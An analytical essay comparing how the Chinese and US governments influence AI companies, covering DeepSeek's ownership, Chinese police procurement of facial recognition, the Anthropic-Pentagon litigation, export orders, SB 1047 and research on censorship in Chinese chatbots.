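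DeepSeek has no duty to publish the size of the AI fund's stake, but a filing by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun allows a rough estimate. Korrun told its stock exchange in July that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, according to Reuters' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026). At the same price, the AI fund's 980 million yuan would buy about 0.28%. However, the AI fund may have paid a different price, and Korrun did not specify what rights the shares in its filing carried.

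Much more state money arrived in the second round, in the autumn, when state-backed institutions supplied 27% of the total, compared with 2% in June. The investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment banks CITIC Securities and CICC. The figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as reported in World Journal's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*.

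| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of the company | About 351 billion yuan, implied by the filing | 615.5 billion yuan |
| Two largest outside investors | Tencent, 10 billion; CATL, 5 billion | Tencent, 10 billion; CATL, 10 billion |
| State-backed share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| New investors with votes | The national AI fund | None |

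The second-round investors hold their interest through another partnership, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. Liang owns 99% of the partnership's managing partner, a company that holds just 0.0001% of the partnership but controls how it votes. Liang has given himself something like a golden share. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site, puts his total direct and indirect holding at about 67.42%.

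If each investor's stake is proportional to what it paid, state-backed institutions now own roughly 5% of DeepSeek. They hold nearly all of that through the partnership, where they cannot vote. The AI fund's voting stake is probably below 0.3%. So Graylin is correct to call DeepSeek "partially state-owned", but the phrase could easily mislead readers about who controls the company.

Under Chinese company law, a merger or a change to the articles of association needs two-thirds of the votes, and ordinary decisions need fewer, so the AI fund's vote is too small to block anything. The fund might have negotiated a veto in a separate agreement, of the kind golden shares often carry, but published reports describe only votes and the freedom to sell. Its direct shareholding is probably more useful for getting information, since a shareholder in this type of company can ask to see the company's accounts.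 The other investors received little information, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*.

CIW goes further and concludes that any business dealing with DeepSeek is really dealing with Liang and Beijing. This may well be true, but the vote is weak evidence for it. DeepSeek wants to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, which requires the cooperation of Chinese regulators, and Graylin reports that Beijing is reluctant to let its leading firms list abroad instead. He also thinks DeepSeek's valuation depends partly on expected long-term state support. The government could use the listing or the prospect of support to influence DeepSeek even if it owned no shares.

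There is also some evidence of independence. World Journal reports that some state investors stayed out of the second round because they would not accept its structure, and that DeepSeek barely negotiated over the terms. It had little need to, since the round raised twice its original target, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). A private Chinese company thus went without these state investors' money rather than give up votes, and suffered no obvious harm. But the investors were asking for ordinary shareholder rights, and a founder who can refuse those may still comply with a political request.

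### Police contracts and facial recognition

The best evidence on what the Chinese state gets by buying AI concerns facial recognition, an older technology. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether local police bought more of it after unrest, whether it reduced later unrest, and how the contracts affected the firms that won them.

The study measured unrest using 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that codes news reports. It also searched almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those awarded to 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition software. Police and other public security bodies had awarded 28,023 of the matching contracts. Only 14% of the firms had won a public security contract, but those firms averaged more than 25 each. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang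 province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

The researchers first compared each prefecture (the level of government below a province) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid growth, might cause both, so the researchers also used weather, which affects whether people turn out to protest but is unlikely to affect police purchasing directly. An algorithm selected the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather variables, their combinations, and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. This method gave an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

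The larger figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how the algorithm randomly splits the data. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 100 different random splits, the median estimate was 0.24, which still supports the basic finding but is closer to the result of the simple comparison.

The purchases also seem to have curbed unrest. In prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more facial recognition technology, weather that favours protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and state banks had no clear effect, so general enthusiasm for technology in some places probably does not explain the result.

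Beraja and colleagues studied what happened after an AI firm received its first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, the firm produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Firms produced more commercial software as well as more government software, including surveillance tools. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting, although from a low base, since the researchers found only 176 export deals in the whole industry. The contracts probably helped by providing revenue and access to police data, which firms can reuse in other products.

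So the police changed what companies built without having to order it, but this didn't necessarily make the companies easier to control. Commercial customers and exports give a firm other income, which should make it less dependent on the police. The government also depends on the companies, and the researchers suggest that a government that keeps needing the technology has a reason to protect its makers' property.

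The study counts registered software products, most of which are probably modest improvements, and its data don't show whether any firm wanted to refuse a contract. Its classification of software as commercial or governmental had a median accuracy of only 72%. Facial recognition also depends heavily on images of faces, which police have in enormous numbers. A company training a language model has less need of anything the police own, so procurement may give the state less influence over DeepSeek than over a camera company.

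The Chinese military buys from private firms too. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed published notices of AI contracts in 2025 and found many private companies among the suppliers, alongside universities and the traditional state-owned arms makers. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to which Chinese companies do military work. The notices are incomplete, since the most sensitive purchases are presumably secret.

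### Private capital and government levers in the United States

American labs have access to far more private money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic $65 billion in May, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026). DeepSeek's two rounds together raised about $23 billion. By the end of June, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Jernite and colleagues. Each figure is roughly ten times DeepSeek's valuation in the autumn.

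This makes a US lab less likely to need a government investor, but the lab can still depend on powerful backers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have often given model developers computing power or credits in return for equity, which ties the developers to their platforms. According to Jernite and colleagues, the three companies provided 84% of the US cloud offering in late 2024, so a lab that fell out with its cloud provider would have few alternatives. American labs may therefore be less independent than their lack of state shareholders suggests, though other companies hold the leverage over them in this case.

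The US government has become a shareholder in technology firms as well, mainly in companies that supply the AI industry. In August 2025 it took a large minority stake in the chipmaker Intel by turning promised subsidies into shares. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. On paper, a large stake with so few rights is almost the opposite of a golden share. Yet Trump had considerable influence over Intel before the government owned any of it. About two weeks before the deal, he publicly called on the company's chief executive to resign.

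In the same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government a share of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. The government didn't need to own part of either company because it could block the sales, and the companies preferred losing some of the revenue to losing all of it. Chinese companies that need a regulator's permission may face similar pressure, although the American demand was for money and didn't concern what the product could say.

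### Contracts without ownership

Government purchases connect Washington more directly to the labs. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The contracts were small compared with what these companies were raising privately, and much smaller than the government's general spending on cloud computing. Major federal agencies committed roughly $7 billion to cloud computing in the 2022 financial year, according to Jernite and colleagues. Most of that went to the same few cloud companies that invest in the labs.

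A lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars could probably do without the revenue from a military contract, but a government can also affect what the lab's other customers do. If it uses a security designation to tell its contractors to stop using a lab's model, the lab loses their business as well as the government's, and cloud companies with large federal contracts have to consider whether to keep selling the model. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Department of War showed that such a designation can hurt a fully private company more than an ordinary minority shareholder could.

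The same applies in China, where a local government may be a start-up's customer, landlord and source of computing power at once. A founder can keep all the voting rights and still depend on officials for most of what the company needs. The proportion of a company's revenue and computing power that comes from the state would therefore measure its independence better than the share register does, but private labs in both countries publish very little about where their revenue and computing power come from.

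## What happened when companies and governments clashed

A company's dependence on its government matters most when the two want different things. Seven episodes between 2020 and 2026, four Chinese and three American, give some idea of what happens then. They can be compared by what the state wanted, what the company could refuse, who decided, and how each ended.

### Ant's halted listing

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce group Alibaba, told a finance conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. Ma also controlled Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay. Ant was about to sell roughly $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest share offering in history. The securities regulator had approved the Shanghai part three days before the speech.

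On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. Officials published draft rules on online lending the same day. On 3 November the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to start, and Ant then halted its Hong Kong listing.

The regulators' worry about Ant was reasonable. Ant arranged a huge number of consumer loans, but banks and other investors held about 98% of the credit and would have taken most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. The draft rules would have required a lender like Ant to fund at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank. The timing of the suspension is harder to explain on financial grounds, because Ant's business had not changed in the 13 days since the listing was approved. The Wall Street Journal reported that month, citing unnamed officials, that Xi had personally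 decided to stop the listing.

Ma then made no public appearances for just under three months, until he addressed rural teachers by video on 20 January 2021. He kept a low profile afterwards and spent long periods abroad before returning to mainland China in March 2023. On 17 February 2025 he sat in the front row when Xi met business leaders in Beijing. Wang overstates Ma's absence by calling it a "five-year disappearance from public view".

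China's market regulator also fined Alibaba, which Jack Ma co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021, and the company publicly accepted the penalty. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and six months later regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan.

Alibaba had been bolder in January 2015, when its Taobao marketplace publicly attacked a regulator's survey of counterfeit goods and announced a formal complaint against a named official. Within days the regulator withdrew a critical report on Alibaba and said the report had no legal force. Alibaba tried nothing like that after the Ant decision. Ant is a finance company, so its case is only indirect evidence about AI, through the caution Wang thinks other founders learned from it.

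### Manus and the sale to Meta

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or booking with little supervision. Its founders started the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials opened an investigation and barred Manus executives from leaving the country during it. The government then blocked the deal on national security grounds, according to Wang.

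Manus's move to Singapore evidently did not put it beyond Beijing's reach. Its executives were in China when Beijing barred them from leaving, and an exit ban applies to people wherever their company is registered and whoever owns its shares. Meta could not have identified this risk from the share register or the contract data.

The company also could not appeal or sue, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes decisions in national security reviews final. US law gives companies only somewhat more protection. The US president can also block a foreign purchase, and no court may review the president's decision itself. But in 2014 a federal appeals court sided with Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that had bought wind farms near a US Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence against it and let it respond.

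The founders may not have lost much money. At the Shanghai conference in July, Graylin and colleagues heard that Tencent was buying Manus for more than Meta had offered. If that is right, the government decided who could own the company but didn't stop its founders from getting rich, a milder outcome than Ma's. Government control over who can buy a company is still a severe limit for a start-up whose best customers and buyers are abroad.

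### How the chatbot rules changed in 2023

The drafting of China's rules for generative AI is evidence that Chinese companies do not simply obey, despite the cases of Ant and Manus. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final text, published on 13 July, lightened many of the duties.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public | Public services only, with an explicit exemption for research and development not offered to the public |
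| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve those qualities |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report the matter, with no fixed period for retraining |
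| Users' identity | Providers must ask for real names | No such clause, though other laws still require real names for many online services |
| Overuse | Prevent all users from becoming addicted or too reliant | Prevent minors from doing so |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Suspension or termination of the service, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension of the service, no fine |
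| Promotion of AI | General support for innovation | New articles on shared computing power and public training data, and a promise of "tolerant and prudent" supervision |

The change to the accuracy clauses mattered most. Language models sometimes produce false statements, and no developer in 2023 knew how to prevent this, so a company could have complied with the April draft only by keeping its chatbot off the market. The research exemption also helped, because it let laboratories build and test models without asking permission. Removing the fine made little difference to a company as large as Tencent.

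Officials relaxed the duties that were expensive or technically impossible to meet but kept the ones that protected the Party. The clauses on political content barely changed. Providers still had to uphold core socialist values and avoid the same forbidden subjects, and they remained legally responsible for what their chatbots produced.

It is less clear who persuaded them. Chinese lawyers and academics had criticised the accuracy duty in print, and companies had good reason to object during the comment period, but the CAC did not publish the comments or say which it had accepted. Some of the pressure probably came from inside the government. The CAC issued the draft alone but issued the final text with six other bodies, including the NDRC and the science and industry ministries, which all want a large AI industry. The leadership was also worried at the time about falling behind ChatGPT.

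So the companies may have won because powerful ministries already wanted the same thing. The episode is therefore good evidence that Chinese officials listen to technical objections, but weaker evidence that a company can resist something the whole leadership wants.

### The reported limits on exporting models

A possible conflict over open-weight models would be a better test, because what the state wants may reduce the companies' revenue. In July 2026 the press reported limits on foreign access that could extend even to unreleased models. MacCarthy (2026) goes further in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writing that China is moving toward requiring its best models to be closed. That claim is too strong, because the reports available to him described a measure still under consideration.

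The lab leaders Graylin met in Shanghai that month felt no such pressure and described Alibaba's decision to keep certain models closed as a business choice. Graylin offered three possible explanations for why their account differed from the press reports.

Each of these explanations has different implications for the companies' independence. If the labs had not heard, officials were discussing the future of the labs' main export with bigger companies but not with them. If ministries disagreed, the labs would have potential allies inside the government, much as they seem to have had in 2023. If the plan covered only the few most capable models, a lab could keep giving away last year's model and lose relatively little. None of this shows yet whether a lab could refuse. That would become clear if officials asked a lab to withhold a particular model and the lab either published it anyway or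 quietly changed its plans.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The best-documented clash in either country was between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of the company's Claude models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. That autumn, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance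 data.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts what happened next. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats are inconsistent, because one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

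Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. By then the federal personnel office had blocked Claude, and the Treasury, the health department and others were also ending their use of it.

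The department had relied on two statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. The courts reached opposite results.

Lin's case concerned a military procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. She issued a provisional ruling for Anthropic on 26 March and a final one on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, denied the company a hearing beforehand and exceeded the statute. Hegseth's ban on all dealings between contractors and Anthropic had no basis in the law. The department had also dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during an operation, because the company has no access to a model once the military has installed it. The ruling leaves the department free to buy its AI from another company, as MeriTalk noted.

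She was particularly struck by the government's later behavior. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo that called Anthropic a hostile company, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity, and the press reported that the NSA had begun using it. It is hard to believe these officials thought Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

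The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation, two to one.

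Differences in the wording of the two statutes explain part of the split. The 2018 act covers "any person" who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive, so training Claude to decline certain tasks counted as manipulation. The judges thought the military could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude would fail to act when needed.

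That reading covers many companies, because nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected to it in her dissent, writing that a contractor in Anthropic's position must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

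The courts disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording of the statutes does not explain why. Lin found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The disagreement matters for measuring company independence because, if the majority is right, Anthropic could have criticized the government as harshly as it liked and still avoided exclusion by accepting the term.

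For now, Anthropic has won back the right to deal with military contractors in general, but the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) says the government "only had to win once to create risks", because a contractor that relies on Claude may have to remove it or lose federal work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

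Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are not many to forecast from, and full-court rehearings are rare.

Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, in one of the largest listings ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic was then nearly nine months into an open fight with the president, whereas Ant lost its listing ten days after a speech.

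### The order on Fable 5

Anthropic had less recourse in a second dispute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control rules to bar "foreign nationals" from using Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released. According to Asia Society, officials feared that foreign governments or criminals would jailbreak it (trick it into ignoring its safety training).

A company that runs a chatbot might have to cut off far more people than the government intended to comply with an order phrased that way, because it usually knows roughly where its users are but not their nationality. It also has little recourse in court, since Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies (and one of those Lin applied against the Department of War). A constitutional claim would still be possible, but it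 is slower and harder to win.

The administration later reversed the order, restoring access to the model, but officials still have the power they used to issue it. MacCarthy calls the arrangement a "de-facto licensing regime", in which officials use export controls to decide which American models the public may have. One order, since withdrawn, is weak evidence of a regime. But he is right that foreign customers have now seen the US government cut off access to an American model, and some of them will presumably want an alternative that Washington can't control. The episode also shows Chinese negotiators that the US government can quickly restrict a released model, even without a law written for that purpose.

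### How a California safety bill failed

American companies can also stop a rule before it becomes law. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

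Meta, Google, OpenAI and several investment firms opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. They argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, discourage the release of open weights, and deal with a national matter in one state. Eight members of Congress from California also asked the governor to veto it. Anthropic proposed amendments instead, and in August the legislature adopted several of them, dropping a planned state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported the bill.

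The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He could have reached that view without being lobbied, so the veto can't be attributed to lobbying alone. The amendments are clearer evidence of company influence, since they followed Anthropic's requests quite closely. A year later Newsom signed the transparency law now in force, which has no shutdown requirement and no compulsory outside audit.

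The Chinese chatbot rules changed in a similar way. In both countries, officials proposed strict rules, companies or experts objected, and the final text was less strict. But Californians could read the companies' signed letters and watch legislators vote, while nobody outside the Chinese government can say which company asked the CAC for what.

### Suing, publishing and finding allies

Six of the episodes have gone far enough to compare directly. The possible limits on Chinese model exports have not.

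| Case | What the state wanted | What the company could refuse | Who decided | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Control over a fast-growing lender, and perhaps over its founder | Nothing openly | Financial regulators, reportedly Xi | No listing; Ma gave up control |
| Manus | To keep the company out of American hands | Little, once its executives could not travel | Security reviewers | Sale to Meta blocked |
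| 2023 chatbot rules | AI that companies could build and the Party could control | Nothing formally, but it could object to the draft | CAC and six other bodies | Lighter duties, same political limits |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Claude for all lawful uses | Two uses, at the cost of military business | President and secretary, then two courts | One win, one loss, rehearing requested |
| Fable 5 | To keep foreigners off the model | Probably nothing at first | Commerce Department | Government reversed the order |
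| SB 1047 | Safety duties and liability | It could fight the bill before it became law | Legislature and governor | Amendments, a veto, then a weaker law |

Anthropic could publicly refuse its government and then challenge it in court, where officials had to explain their actions to a judge. The department gave Anthropic the documents behind its formal decision only after the company sued, and Lin's order then described their contents publicly. No comparable public record exists for Ant or Manus.

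The Clearinghouse's record lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired military officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, four technology trade associations, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians also backed the company, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

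A think tank close to Trump sided with the government and urged the court to leave the ruling alone, using Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of AI as an argument, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

The case of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi suggests that whether a company can successfully challenge a government in court depends on which government it is, rather than on how combative the company's executives are. In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi on a list of companies with ties to the Chinese military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued in Washington two weeks later. A judge blocked the ban in March, and in May the Pentagon agreed to take the company off the list. Chinese law also allows companies to sue government agencies, and people bring many such cases every year, but no large technology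 company has taken a national regulator to court over a decision as political as the one about Ant.

Chinese companies bargain inside the system by commenting on drafts, lobbying friendly ministries, and explaining in private why a rule won't work, and they have no other recourse if this fails. Bargaining can be quicker than a lawsuit. It softened the chatbot rules in about three months, while Anthropic has spent most of a year in court and still cannot sell to the Pentagon. Bargaining also seems to work best when the company's request serves a state goal, such as catching up with the United States.

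### Coercion in Washington

Anthropic was free to sue, but the government harmed it first. Agencies cut off its products within days, before the company had a formal notice or a chance to reply, and Trump threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. The Intel and Nvidia deals of 2025 followed a similar pattern, with each company agreeing after an official threat or a withheld licence.

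The law may also be moving in the government's favour. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the D.C. Circuit's decision exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand. Anthropic is a party to the case, but Henderson made much the same point from the bench. If the ruling stands, a future secretary could threaten a designation and usually would not need to carry it out. A smaller company with one big defence customer would be foolish to risk a designation by refusing.

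Wang writes that Chinese AI companies are not independent in the way American ones are. The cases support her on what happens after a company refuses, but less on how free it is to refuse, because an American company that depends on federal contracts or export licences can also lose a lot of money by refusing. The personal risks differ more. Amodei faced insults and threats from the president but kept his company and could travel freely, while Ma lost control of Ant and the Manus executives could not leave China.

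### The clashes that never happened

The evidence in this section comes from disputes that became public, and most disagreements between companies and governments probably don't. Suppose two governments each make 100 demands. Companies in the first country give in to 60 and publicly fight 40, while companies in the second give in to 99 and fight one. A researcher relying on newspaper stories would find 40 clashes in the first country and one in the second, and might conclude that the first government is more coercive, although companies there are much freer to say no.

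The Pentagon dispute includes an example of what such a researcher would miss. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. The other vendors may have agreed with the department, negotiated limits of their own, or given way to pressure and signed terms they disliked. Hegseth's remark is consistent with all three.

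Disputes in the US usually become public when a company resists and files a lawsuit or talks to reporters, while those in China usually do when the state punishes somebody or when foreigners are involved, as they were with Ant's Hong Kong investors and with Meta. The known Chinese cases are therefore likely to be the harshest ones.

Successful resistance in China is also hard to see. A Chinese founder who privately talks an official out of a demand has good reason to keep quiet, because publicity would embarrass the official and might bring the demand back. DeepSeek's refusal to give votes to most of its state investors became public only because a large funding round produces documents. Chinese AI companies may both comply and win more often than the known cases suggest. Those cases are much better evidence of what a company can do once a dispute is public than of how often companies in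 either country give in.

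## What may be said about AI, and what the public thinks

The public's silence is as hard to interpret as that of companies. Political scientists have been trying for more than a decade to distinguish contentment in China from the effects of fear and censorship. They have mostly studied subjects other than AI, but their experiments are stronger evidence than the scattered cases about AI itself.

### What Chinese censors remove

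In 2011, posts on Chinese blogs and forums usually appeared before a human censor read them. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) used software to copy posts before the censors reached them, then check repeatedly which ones had disappeared. Over six months they collected about 3.7 million posts from 1,382 sites and analysed a random sample of about 127,000. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online game. Censors removed about 13% of posts, mostly within a day.

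The researchers tested whether censors were removing criticism of the state or anything that might help people organise. Online discussion comes in bursts, so they found 87 bursts and identified the event behind each one. They counted an event as having "collective action potential" if it involved a protest or a crowd offline, a person who had organised one before, or the kind of nationalist feeling that had led to protests in the past. They compared the share of posts removed during each burst with the share removed on the same topic at other times. The share was 27 percentage points higher on average during events with collective action potential, and slightly lower than usual during bursts about government policy or other news.

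They next checked whether it mattered which side a post took. For three events of the dangerous kind, including protests in Inner Mongolia, censors removed about 80% of the posts that took a side, whether they attacked the government or supported it. For three sensitive policy subjects, including the one-child policy, they removed about 10%, again for both sides. Censors left up a post that called one city's officials shameless and greedy, but took down one that condemned a bomber and praised the government's record on housing. They also removed posts about a false rumour that the iodine in salt protects against radiation, apparently because it had sent crowds to the shops.

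Once an event looked dangerous, Chinese censors removed nearly all discussion of it, and they did not seem to judge whether each post called for action. The summary people sometimes give, that the censors allow criticism and delete calls to protest, is therefore not quite right. They also removed two subjects at a high rate all the time, pornography and criticism of the censors themselves.

Researchers who only observe published posts can miss censorship, because many sites use automatic filters that hold posts back before anyone can see them. To get around this, King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, opened accounts on 100 social media sites and submitted 1,200 unique posts between April and July 2013. Native speakers wrote the posts for the study. Some posts were about current events with collective action potential, such as a land protest in the village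 of Panxu and deadly clashes in Xinjiang. Others were about ordinary political news, such as a corruption policy. Each event had posts for and against the government, and the researchers assigned them to accounts at random.

Writing about a collective action event raised a post's chance of being censored by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Supporting the government made no clear difference to that chance, even on sensitive topics or when the post named a leader.

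The team also set up a private forum in China so that it could buy the standard software and ask the supplier's staff how to censor properly. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The software offered a wide choice of filters, and sites used them very differently. Of the 100 sites in the experiment, 66 automatically held back at least some posts. The filters worked badly, and if anything they caught slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that criticised it, because both kinds contain the same keywords. Human censors then corrected the mistakes. Officials set the aim and left companies to find the method, as they did a decade later with the filing system for chatbots.

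### What later research changed

The claim that criticism is safe has not held up very well. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) pointed out that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official consultations, in which the government had asked the public to criticise its proposals. It may not tolerate criticism it has not requested. Gueorguiev and Malesky recommend a more cautious version of the original thesis. This objection applies less to the 2014 experiment because the researchers chose the subjects themselves, but that experiment covered only eight policy subjects over a few weeks.

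Critics fare worse in studies of WeChat, China's main messaging app. In an experiment on information shared in smaller circles, Ji and Bowersox (2022), in *Censorship in the Semi-private Domain*, found that censors were equally hostile to criticism of the government and calls for collective action. Around the Party's 2017 congress, WeChat blocked messages containing certain combinations of keywords, including criticism, speculation about leaders and even neutral references to policy. It blocked combinations about Xi at a higher rate than others and for longest. Tai and Fu (2020), in *Specificity, Conflict, and Focal Point*, compared 2,280 pairs of similar WeChat articles, where censors had removed one article in each pair and left the other. Their explanation concerns how specific an article is and whether people could rally around it, which is closer to the original theory.

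The original data are also old, with posts from 2011 and 2013, before most of the tightening under Xi. It seems reasonable to keep the finding about priorities, which several methods support, and to drop the idea that critics have nothing to fear. Organising is the most dangerous online activity, criticising Xi is risky, and complaining about a policy or a local official is often possible.

If the same priorities apply to AI, censors would probably leave up a driver's post saying he has lost his income to robotaxis. They would probably delete a post about drivers gathering outside a robotaxi company's office, even if it urged them to stay calm. The chatbot rules reflect the same worry about social mobilisation. Researchers could test this prediction fairly cheaply by repeating the 2014 experiment with posts about AI.

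### What Chinese chatbots will not discuss

Censors can delete a post after somebody writes it, but a chatbot produces its answers on the spot, so the company has to control them in advance. To measure the effect, Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine language models, four of them Chinese. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked each model each question in about 100 separate conversations. The table shows how often the models refused to answer when asked in Chinese.

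| Model | Year of the version tested | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five non-Chinese models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and sometimes false. DeepSeek gave a completely inaccurate answer about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. The Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within that range, at about 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another, when asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet according to law.

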